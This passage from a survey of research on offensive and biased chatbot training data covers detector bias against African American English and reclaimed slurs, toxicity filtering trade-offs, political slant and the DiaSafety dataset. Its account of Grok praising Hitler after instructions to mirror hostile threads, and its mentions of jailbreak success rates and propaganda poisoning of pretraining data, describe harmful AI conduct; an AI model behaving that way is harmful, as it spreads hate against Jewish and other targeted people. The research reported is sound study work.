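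Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the same labeled tweets that Davidson's group had used for the classifier in the 2017 audit. It wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. But its accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Crowd workers had labeled a large share of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that overused the label would still usually agree with the workers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African Americans.

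Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also trained a logistic regression classifier on those tweets, as in the original. They ran it on tweets by users whose vocabulary resembled that of either Black or white neighborhoods. It labeled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets as offensive, and 4.9% and 1.9%, respectively, as hate speech.

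Differences this large can distort a comparison between corpora. At these rates, the classifier would flag 6.5% of tweets as offensive in an entirely white-aligned corpus, but 7.6% if a tenth of the tweets were black-aligned. That increase of 1.1 percentage points is larger than the 0.87-point gap between Twitter and Reddit Politics in the 2017 audit, so a difference in dialect alone could produce a gap of that size.

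These rates do not prove that the classifier is wrong, because nobody had labeled the tweets for actual offense. African American users might post more offensive tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested part of this objection by comparing only tweets that contained a variant of the n-word that many African Americans use casually. The word was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets. The classifier labeled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets containing it as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. Much of the original gap may therefore come from how often each group uses certain words.

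The classifier is still wrong about those words if they do not offend the people who exchange them. Sap and colleagues gathered some evidence on this by asking crowd workers to rate tweets with and without information about the author's dialect or likely race. Without it, the workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Most of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the original labels evidently depended partly on the raters not having this information.

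Both studies infer dialect from vocabulary, which could exaggerate the gap if the same words also trigger the detector. Sap and colleagues therefore ran their classifier on tweets by people who had reported their own race. It gave the offensive class an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors. This gap is smaller, but it does not depend on inferring dialect.

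A tool can also underrate abuse in a language it handles less well. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. An audit that relied on those scores could make an abusive Hindi forum look more polite than a mild English one.

### Reclaimed slurs

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tests whether detectors can recognize slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. The researchers took 109 tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with other slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, but 82.4% if the author was an outsider.

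A tool that analyzes only the words cannot make this distinction. Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, another toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and three language models. When the author was a member of the group, the tools' precision ranged from 0.15 to 0.40, so at least 60% of the texts they flagged were harmless. A tool at the bottom of that range would do little better than flagging texts at random. The tools also did badly on texts that made the author's membership clear, for example by calling the group "us". Perspective's precision on those texts was 0.08, so about 11 of every 12 flags were wrong.

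Dorn and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by starting from tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic, which puts that tool at a particular disadvantage. The language models they tested, such as GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. Telling the models only who the author was did little to improve their results on texts by group members. Adding worked examples with explanations helped more and raised Llama 2's F1 from about 0.3 to 0.53.

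A detector seldom has information about who wrote a text. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) used a tweet and its author's profile to estimate how likely the author was to be LGBTQ+. On Italian and Spanish tweets, its system recognized reclaimed slurs about as well as a strong model that lacked this estimate. Such methods also require sensitive guesses about people's private lives. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a good tool should take the speaker and the conversation into account, but warn that this means holding more personal data about the people most vulnerable to the risk.

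Having community members label the texts may not solve the problem, because they may disagree with each other. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Each annotator judged 100 texts containing a slur that their own community had partly reclaimed. Their agreement was at most 0.33 on every question, where 1 would be perfect. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

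Dorn's annotators agreed much more, with a score of 0.80 for texts by group members. They worked from a definition of harm with 11 criteria, whereas Chance's annotators had no training and answered according to their own preferences. Part of the agreement in such studies may therefore come from the instructions, not from a shared view within the community. Chance's annotators were also few and came through professional networks for people in AI, so they cannot represent whole communities. Their disagreement still shows that members of the same community can give different answers.

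Chance and colleagues also compared the share of annotators who would report each text with Perspective's score for identity attacks. For the n-word, the two differed by 0.42 on average when annotators assumed a Black author, but by only 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. Perspective therefore scored these texts roughly as if outsiders had written them. For the b-word, which is now common in mainstream speech, the difference was slightly larger when annotators assumed an outsider. An auditor could not correct for both patterns by subtracting the same amount from the score of every text with a reclaimed slur.

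### Tracing training text to its source

Large training corpora mix text from many websites, usually without recording which community produced or shared it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reconstructed part of this history for OpenWebText, an open imitation of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenWebText contains about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a popularity score of at least 3. Subreddits therefore influenced this corpus mainly through the links their members shared and upvoted.

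The researchers matched the pages to Reddit's records and found that at least 212,000 of them, about 3%, had been shared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). These pages contained substantially more toxic text than those from other subreddits. OpenAI had not released the addresses of GPT-2's training pages, so the researchers looked for text that appeared in both corpora. They found that GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

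The true numbers are probably higher because the records were incomplete. But a page linked from a banned subreddit is not necessarily hateful, since the members also shared ordinary news. Perspective rated 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents as toxic, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText. OpenAI had excluded a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits, so blocking communities by name evidently did not keep the rate down.

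Newer corpora rely more on crawling the web directly, which makes the source communities harder to identify. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), a language model checked three million pages for harmful content. It classed 4.1% of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, as toxic. The rate was 3.9% for FineWeb and 2.11% for C4, two training corpora filtered from Common Crawl. More than half of the toxic pages from Common Crawl were sexual. The paper groups these results by type of harm and not by the community that wrote the pages.

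Filtering can also remove a community's harmless text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training corpora for African American English, using a program that recognizes its typical vocabulary. They found it in 0.07% of the documents in C4 and 0.007% of those in RedPajama. C4's makers had deleted every page that contained a word on a block list. By Deas and colleagues' counts, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American English. They also tested 16 more recent filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English.

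Much of the dialect that remains does not come from everyday conversation. About 12% of the documents identified as African American English in C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Native speakers who read a sample judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The search program also mistook lists of rappers' names for the dialect, so the true share of African American English is probably even lower than measured. A corpus could therefore have a low toxicity score and contain some African American English, yet include almost no examples of how African Americans usually talk.

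Chatbot users are also a source community, since companies train on their chats. Their messages would be hard to score for different reasons. Some users insult a chatbot in ways they would never insult a person. Others paste in an abusive message they have received and ask how to answer it. A detector that scores each message alone would flag the abuser's words and attribute them to the victim. An audit of these logs would need to distinguish abuse of the chatbot, abuse that the user received and wants help answering, and abuse that the user wants the chatbot to write.

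### Whose standard of offense

The errors with dialect and reclaimed slurs often do the most harm to the people the detector was supposed to protect, which is a strong reason to let communities define offense for themselves. People who use a word among themselves usually know best how they mean it, while a general standard tends to reflect the majority's habits. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber argue that a model suited to one community may discriminate against another.

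Consent is another reason to consider local norms. On r/RoastMe, people post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them. A cruel joke about someone's haircut is welcome there but would be abusive in a support group for cancer patients. An auditor who ignores consent would overestimate how much the members of r/RoastMe hurt one another. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) covers r/RoastMe and seven other subreddits, chosen partly because their members accept profanity, and focuses on profanity without consent.

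However, hateful communities also have norms. If the members of r/WhiteRights could decide what was offensive there, their forum might score close to zero for hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that researchers define toxicity together with the people it affects, and record their disagreements instead of averaging them away. This works better than deferring to whoever runs a forum, but it does not settle every case. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber ask what should happen when a white user directs a reclaimed word at a Black user, and researchers may not find an answer in the norms of either person's community.

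A common standard also lets the auditor compare corpora. If the auditor applies one definition of offense to Reddit and another to Twitter, a difference in their rates may come entirely from the definitions. But even a common standard has to specify whose reaction counts, because two reasonable questions can produce different rates. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers who were shown tweets in African American English without information about who had written them said that 26.9% offended them personally, but that 42.5% could offend someone.

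The best argument for a common standard is that a chatbot repeats words outside the community where they were acceptable. A gay man who uses a reclaimed slur with his friends can rely on their shared history, but a chatbot has no such history with a stranger. Because the chatbot is an outsider, the relevant figure from Dorn's study is the 82.4% of texts that annotators considered harmful if an outsider wrote them. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a photograph has not agreed to the rules of r/RoastMe.

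It would therefore make sense to judge the original posts by the norms of the people who wrote them, and the chatbot's replies by the norms of the people who will read them. Posts that the chatbot should not imitate may still be useful for training. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, but point out that these users face barriers when language technology does not understand their dialect. Deleting the dialect from the corpus would make those barriers worse. But training on the next turn does not separate understanding from imitation, so developers who keep such posts need another way to control the chatbot's replies.

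## How far the properties of the data reach the replies

After scoring their four corpora, Henderson and colleagues trained two chatbots on one of them, the Twitter corpus, and scored the replies with the same tools. The replies were about as offensive as the tweets when the chatbots drew their words at random, but far less offensive when they searched for the most probable wording. Offensive training text can therefore lead to offensive replies, but the extent depends on what developers do after collecting the text.

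### Two chatbots trained on Twitter

HRED (hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder) combines three neural networks. One processes the words of each turn, another tracks the conversation across turns, and the third generates the reply word by word. VHRED adds new random numbers for each reply, which makes its replies more varied.

The researchers gave both models Twitter conversations held out from training and generated replies in two ways. Random sampling draws each word according to the probability the model gives it. Beam search looks for the reply that is most probable as a whole. Henderson and colleagues used a version that keeps the five most probable partial replies, extends each by a word, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats this until the replies are complete.

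| Text | Bias (0 to 3) | Sentiment (-1 to 1) | Reading grade | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.155 | 0.400 | 3.2 | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| HRED, random sampling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, random sampling | 0.216 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| HRED, beam search | 0.09 | 0.21 | -2.1 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.144 | 0.246 | 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.48% |

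The 0.48% may be a misprint. The other counts and percentages imply about 750,000 replies per test, and the 3,010 offensive replies from VHRED would then be 0.40%.

Random sampling should produce insults at roughly the rate found in the corpus, because training pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data. Beam search produces fewer because people phrase insults in many ways. Suppose insults have a total probability of 4%, spread evenly over 400 wordings, so each has a probability of 0.01%. If "I don't know" has a probability of 2%, it is 200 times as probable as any single insult. Random sampling will still produce an insult 4% of the time, but a search for the most probable reply will choose "I don't know". The search will choose an insult only if the conversation makes one wording very likely, as it might with a stock phrase after someone has sworn.

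The drawback of beam search is dull conversation. HRED's replies had an average reading grade of -2.1, close to the -2.62 of "I don't know".

Many current systems use a setting called temperature to choose a point between these extremes. The program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the next token has a 96% chance of being polite and a 4% chance of being insulting, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and, after rescaling, lowers the chance of the insult to 0.17%. The model's parameters stay the same, so raising the temperature makes the insult more likely again. A developer who reports how often a chatbot is offensive should therefore also report how the chatbot chose its words.

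The test is weaker evidence that the corpus shaped the replies than the close match in offensive language suggests. Sentiment did not carry over, since the tweets scored 0.40 and all four sets of replies scored between 0.20 and 0.25. The replies may have been shorter, which tends to bring VADER scores closer to zero. The researchers also compared the replies with the whole corpus rather than with people's own answers in the same conversations. Most importantly, they trained on only one corpus. If they had also trained HRED on the Ubuntu chats and found almost no offensive replies, they would have had much better evidence that the difference came from the data.

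### Gendered words after job titles

Henderson and colleagues also tested whether correcting one component of a model would make its output less biased. Many models of the time started from ready-made word vectors, which place words near each other if people use them in similar contexts. These vectors reflect stereotypes, such as a link between certain jobs and men. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues published "debiased" vectors, from which they had removed much of the difference between male and female associations.

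Henderson's group trained one language model with the original vectors and another with the debiased ones, both on a billion words of text. They kept the vectors fixed so that training could not reintroduce stereotypes into them. They gave each model 50 stereotypically male and 50 stereotypically female professions as opening words, generated 1,000 continuations for each profession, and counted gendered words such as "he" and "herself".

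| Professions | Male share, original vectors | Male share, debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Stereotypically female | 71.5% | 69.6% |

For "the evangelist", the male share fell from 83% to 71%, but the averages hardly changed. The researchers apparently trained each model only once, so these small changes could be due to chance.

Male words dominated even after stereotypically female professions, so stereotypes about particular jobs explain little of the imbalance. The most likely cause is that the training text mentions men more often. Correcting the vectors does not remove this imbalance from the text, and the rest of the network still learns from that text which words tend to come next. The gap between the two groups of professions grew slightly after the correction, from 3.9 to 4.8 percentage points. The language models tested were completing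 sentences rather than answering people, but a chatbot that starts from corrected vectors would have the same problem if its training conversations were unbalanced.

### What filtering costs

A more direct remedy is to delete the offensive text before training. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this by pretraining models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the same corpora. They scored each document with Perspective and deleted those that scored above a chosen threshold. Stricter filters made the models less likely to generate toxic text, but also worse at recognizing it. Their accuracy on questions unrelated to toxicity mostly fell as well. The table shows the results for C4, the filtered web corpus, relative to a model trained on all of it.

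| Documents deleted | Text left | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | -0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | -1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | -2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | -2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have done worse only because they had less text to learn from, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they instead deleted the 27% of text that a classifier rated lowest in quality, question answering improved by 1.2%. The type of text deleted therefore matters too, although only a comparison with random deletion could separate its effect from that of the amount deleted.

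Models generated more toxic language when their training data was filtered for quality. Books help explain this, because they are well edited but also contain strong language and erotic scenes. Removing books from the Pile, a mixed corpus of web pages, books, code and other sources, lowered toxic generation by 6.2%. Removing social media raised it by 0.4%, although social media made up only about 1% of the Pile. Developers who assume that conversations are the most toxic part of a large corpus may therefore filter the wrong source.

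A chatbot needs to recognize abuse so that it can respond sensibly when a user is abusive or asks for help with an abusive message. Longpre's group removed different amounts of toxic text from models' training data, and the models with the least removed were best at recognizing abuse. According to *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), the developers of Llama 2 also left some unsafe text in the pretraining data to keep the model useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. They relied on later safeguards to control what the model wrote.

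### Adding 4chan to the training data

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea that a model trained on more toxic text may be easier to make polite afterward. The reasoning depends on how a neural network represents concepts. The network turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medicine, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity will also damage what it writes about medicine.

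Li and colleagues measured this overlap, or entanglement, for a concept $i$ as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. The researchers trained a tiny network to represent 12 artificial patterns in four dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable. Patterns that were rare in the training data had more entangled directions than the others. As the researchers added more examples, their entanglement fell toward the average for the rest. If toxicity behaves the same way, filtering it out would make it harder to isolate later.

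The researchers then pretrained models with one billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, a message board known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models at each step. They kept the amount of C4 text constant across all models.

To see how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize toxic text from the activations in different parts of each network. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. More importantly, a few parts of the network trained with 4chan text became especially good at separating toxic from harmless text, so the researchers could adjust those parts and leave the others alone.

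They did so by steering, which shifts selected activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. They steered 30 parts of each network at three strengths, then used Perspective to score the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Language loss is the average penalty for predicting ordinary web text, so a higher loss means a worse language model.

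| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
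| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, 4chan text made the models more toxic. With steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was the least toxic. Larger shares made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the model trained only on C4.

The strongly steered 4chan model had the lowest toxicity scores, but its language loss of 3.23 means that it typically gave the actual next token only about half the probability that the unsteered C4 model gave it. A fairer comparison is between models with similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the C4 model with strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues had trained their probes on ToxiGen, so the steering may have suited those prompts particularly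 well. The results with weak steering are better evidence for their method, because the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model with medium steering on both collections and had a lower loss.

The benefit also appeared without steering. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of post-training that teaches a model to favor the better of two replies. After DPO, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model without any scored 29.7, while their language losses were nearly equal. The gap was much smaller after training on examples of good answers instead, with scores of 25.8 and 28.0.

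The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to force harmful replies. Among strongly steered models, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time when 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and 46% of the time when none was. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be due to chance.

These models were much smaller than current chatbots and scored only 31% to 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing yields 25%. A larger model may represent toxicity well enough from the small amount of toxic text left after filtering, in which case adding more would only make the unsteered model worse. The toxicity measure, Perspective, is also better at detecting blunt abuse, which is mostly what 4chan contains, than polite prejudice, so a steered model could get a low score by avoiding slurs while still expressing contempt. Li and colleagues warn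 against using 25% toxic data in practice and say that developers should find the best share by experiment. The method would also be a poor choice for a company that lets people download its unsteered model, because they would get the more toxic version.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that deletion alone can backfire. The researchers rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. After the same safety training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences between them appeared only when the researchers trained them further on harmless math problems, which undid some of the safety training.

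| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus rewritten versions of moderately unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The above, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The above, plus explanations of why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

A language model had rewritten the pages to put the unsafe material in context. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The researchers also inserted a marker into unsafe passages, so the model being trained learned to predict the marker wherever such text was likely. When that model generated replies, a modified beam search discarded the half of the partial replies most likely to lead to the marker. Together these measures reduced the share of harmful requests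 that succeeded to about 8%.

Maini's group and Li's both found that the model trained on the cleanest text was not the safest after post-training. But they measured different behavior, and a model can politely explain how to commit fraud or rudely refuse to. Li's group added unaltered abusive text, while Maini's got most of its improvement from text that explained abuse or refused to produce it. A developer who wants a model to understand abuse may therefore not need to train it on raw 4chan posts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, removing the toxicity and keeping any useful facts.

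Filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against abusive language. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained without text related to biological threats still lacked knowledge of the subject even when people tampered with them. This is probably because a model cannot easily work out specialized facts it has never read, whereas insulting someone takes only common words and a hostile attitude. Removing every abusive post would still leave those words in novels, news reports and court records.

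Later experiments suggest that adding good examples during pretraining has lasting effects. For *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers ended one model's pretraining with ordinary web text and another's with text about safety, then gave both the same post-training. On one set of unsafe requests, the web-text model scored 51.2 for harmful responses and the safety-text model scored 35.7. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that safety text helps most in ordinary use if developers add it at the start of pretraining or about a fifth of the way through.

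None of these experiments repeats the 4chan test on a large model, so the best amount of toxic text for a current chatbot is still unknown. In practice, developers combine methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal details out of a language model's pretraining text, then separately training the model to follow safety principles.

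### Political slant

A filter for hate speech does little about political slant, because people can argue for either side politely. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether models pick up the politics of their training text. They took six collections of text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and subreddits, removed probable hate speech, and trained two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on each collection. They then measured the models' positions with the political compass test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements and gives separate social and economic scores from -10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right).

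Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning subreddits, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to -3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score more than news did (by an average of 1.60, compared with 0.64), while news changed its economic score more (by 0.90, compared with 0.61). Because the researchers started from the same model each time and changed only the added text, the experiment is good evidence that slant in the data can cause slant in a model.

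The slant also affected how well the models detected abuse. Feng and colleagues trained the altered versions of RoBERTa to recognize hate speech. The versions trained on left-leaning text scored about 90 at detecting hatred of Black people, and those trained on right-leaning text scored 88 to 89. The right-leaning versions did slightly better at detecting hatred of white people. These gaps are small, but they complicate corpus audits, because a detector can pick up political bias from its training text and then misjudge the text it checks.

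Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the same link in complete training corpora. They used language models to classify samples from four pretraining datasets and two post-training datasets. About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. The post-training data had about half as much political content, but left-leaning documents were 4.5 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. The classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

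The researchers then compared the positions in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, an open model, it was already above 0.9 before post-training. The positions in the four pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The result fits the view that models pick up the general slant of the web, but it cannot establish that a particular dataset caused a particular model's answers. Ceron and colleagues also say that the correlation does not prove cause.

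Some of the slant may be deliberate. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how people can post propaganda in bulk on web pages they do not own, where crawlers may collect it for training. Such text need not be toxic, so a toxicity filter could miss it.

### What post-training leaves behind

Post-training can hide a slant without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 openings before and after post-training. The earlier version took on whatever partisan voice the opening suggested. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but after "Medicare for All would", it wrote that the plan would be a disaster for the American people. The post-trained version called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides.

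Tam had also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. The openings' activations spanned a range of 1.75 along this direction in the earlier version, but only 0.40 in the post-trained one. When she then steered both versions toward partisan features, the earlier version began to write partisan attacks or advocacy, while the post-trained version stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between the model's knowledge of partisanship and its writing, but left the knowledge intact.

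"Cut" is probably too strong, because Tam had earlier made the same post-trained model reverse its political positions by steering it along the general partisan direction. She cites that result as a sign that the neutrality is fragile, and suggests that a chatbot could drift toward partisan replies as it picks up a user's politics during a conversation. She did not test this in the 2026 study, which covers only one small model.

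Such internal measures can easily mislead. The post-trained model's balanced replies scored slightly toward the Republican side. Tam traced part of this to a feature that responded to writing style rather than opinion. It picked up numbered points and formal language, which were more common in Republican tweets.

Researchers disagree about how much slant remains in the replies. Tam argues that the left-leaning answers in many studies may come from tests that force a model to agree or disagree, such as those used by Feng's and Ceron's groups. However, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Röttger and colleagues in which models wrote freely about debated issues and still took positions close to those of US Democrats. The test format therefore cannot explain all of the slant, even if it exaggerates some of it.

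### Text read at reply time

A chatbot can also pick up abuse from text it reads while replying, without being trained on it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reads the surrounding posts when it answers users on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online.

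xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. In the company's statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The company said it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human".

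The explanation is plausible because a model's next word depends on all the text before it. An instruction to match the tone of a hateful thread makes hateful words more probable, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. Grok was in a sense imitating posts as HRED had, but it drew on a handful it had just read rather than millions in its training data.

Musk gave a different account. PolitiFact reported that on July 9 he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, he said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through Grok's instructions, but "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model.

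Both accounts may be partly right. The instructions explain why the outburst began after the update, since the underlying model had not changed. But Grok could write fluent neo-Nazi posts only because it had learned from training text how such posts sound, and its post-training did not prevent it from writing them. Outsiders could test how much Grok's training contributed by giving other chatbots the same instructions and threads. If the others refused to write similar posts, the fault would lie largely in how xAI had trained Grok.

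xAI removed the instructions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the new ones told Grok to assume that posts on X and reports in the media are biased, and to trust its own "knowledge and values". This may make Grok less likely to copy a hateful thread, but it also makes the replies depend more on whatever the model absorbed in training. An audit of the training corpus would not have predicted the outburst, and neither would a test in which Grok answered neutral questions. To catch such a fault before release, developers would have to run the chatbot with its final instructions on the kind of hostile threads it will meet.

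## Replies that are unsafe only in context

"I agree" is a harmless reply to a user who says the weather is lovely, but not to one who says women exaggerate their problems at work. A program that scores only the reply must give it the same score in both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them. A better program would have the same problem unless it also read the user's message.

A detector has to work out how the reply relates to what the user said. Scoring the two turns as one text is not enough. A program that looks for hateful words would find them in a user's racist remark and flag the chatbot even if it had politely rejected the remark.

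*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiaSafety, a dataset for training and testing detectors for replies that are unsafe only in context. Every unsafe reply in it is meant to look harmless on its own. Earlier datasets that included the conversation also contained many replies that were insulting by themselves, so a detector could score well on those datasets without using the conversation.

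### The six DiaSafety categories

The taxonomy separates replies that harm the user from those that harm other people.

| Harm to | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Offending user | A user calls the chatbot a troll, and it replies "Aren't you?" |
| The user | Risk ignorance | A user mentions suicide, and the chatbot treats it as a reasonable option |
| The user | Unauthorized expertise | A user asks about a symptom of pneumonia, and the chatbot gives a medical opinion |
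| Others | Toxicity agreement | A user applauds a man for using violence, and the chatbot agrees |
| Others | Biased opinion | A user mentions flying over Cape Verde, and the chatbot bets that the people there are lazy |
| Others | Sensitive topic continuation | A user asks about Donald Trump, and the chatbot calls him a liar |

Some replies fit two categories. A reply agreeing that women exaggerate is toxicity agreement, and it also fits biased opinion, because the labeling instructions for that category included replies that deepen or play down a prejudice in the user's message.

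Two of the categories depend on a view of what chatbots are for. Unauthorized expertise covers medical advice from any general-purpose chatbot, even if the advice is correct. Sensitive topic continuation covers any stated preference on a controversial subject. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people in different regions and cultures disagree about which topics are sensitive, and they collected no data for that category.

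### Where the labels came from

For the other five categories, DiaSafety has 11,492 pairs of a message and a reply, 5,181 of them unsafe. Most come from Reddit, where the researchers searched for keywords and communities likely to yield bad replies. They took others from existing datasets, such as a collection of medical consultations, and had two chatbots, DialoGPT and Blenderbot, answer provocative messages. They then discarded replies that Detoxify, a toxicity detector, scored above 0.3.

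Crowd workers labeled data for three of the categories: offending the user, ignoring a risk and biased opinion. They first judged each reply alone, and the researchers kept only the replies judged safe. The workers then judged each of these together with the user's message. Three workers labeled each pair, and the researchers used the majority label. To find more unsafe pairs, the researchers trained a classifier on the labels so far, had workers label the pairs it rated most likely to be unsafe, and repeated the process.

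Programs labeled the other two categories, one by detecting medical advice and the other by detecting agreement. On a random sample of 200, their labels matched human judgments 92% of the time for medical advice and 93% for agreement. The two categories contain 5,821 pairs, so programs supplied just over half of the labels in the dataset.

The researchers measured agreement among the workers with kappa:

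$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two workers gave the same label, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.50 for offending the user, 0.36 for biased opinion and 0.24 for ignoring a risk. The overall kappa of 0.37 covers only these three categories.

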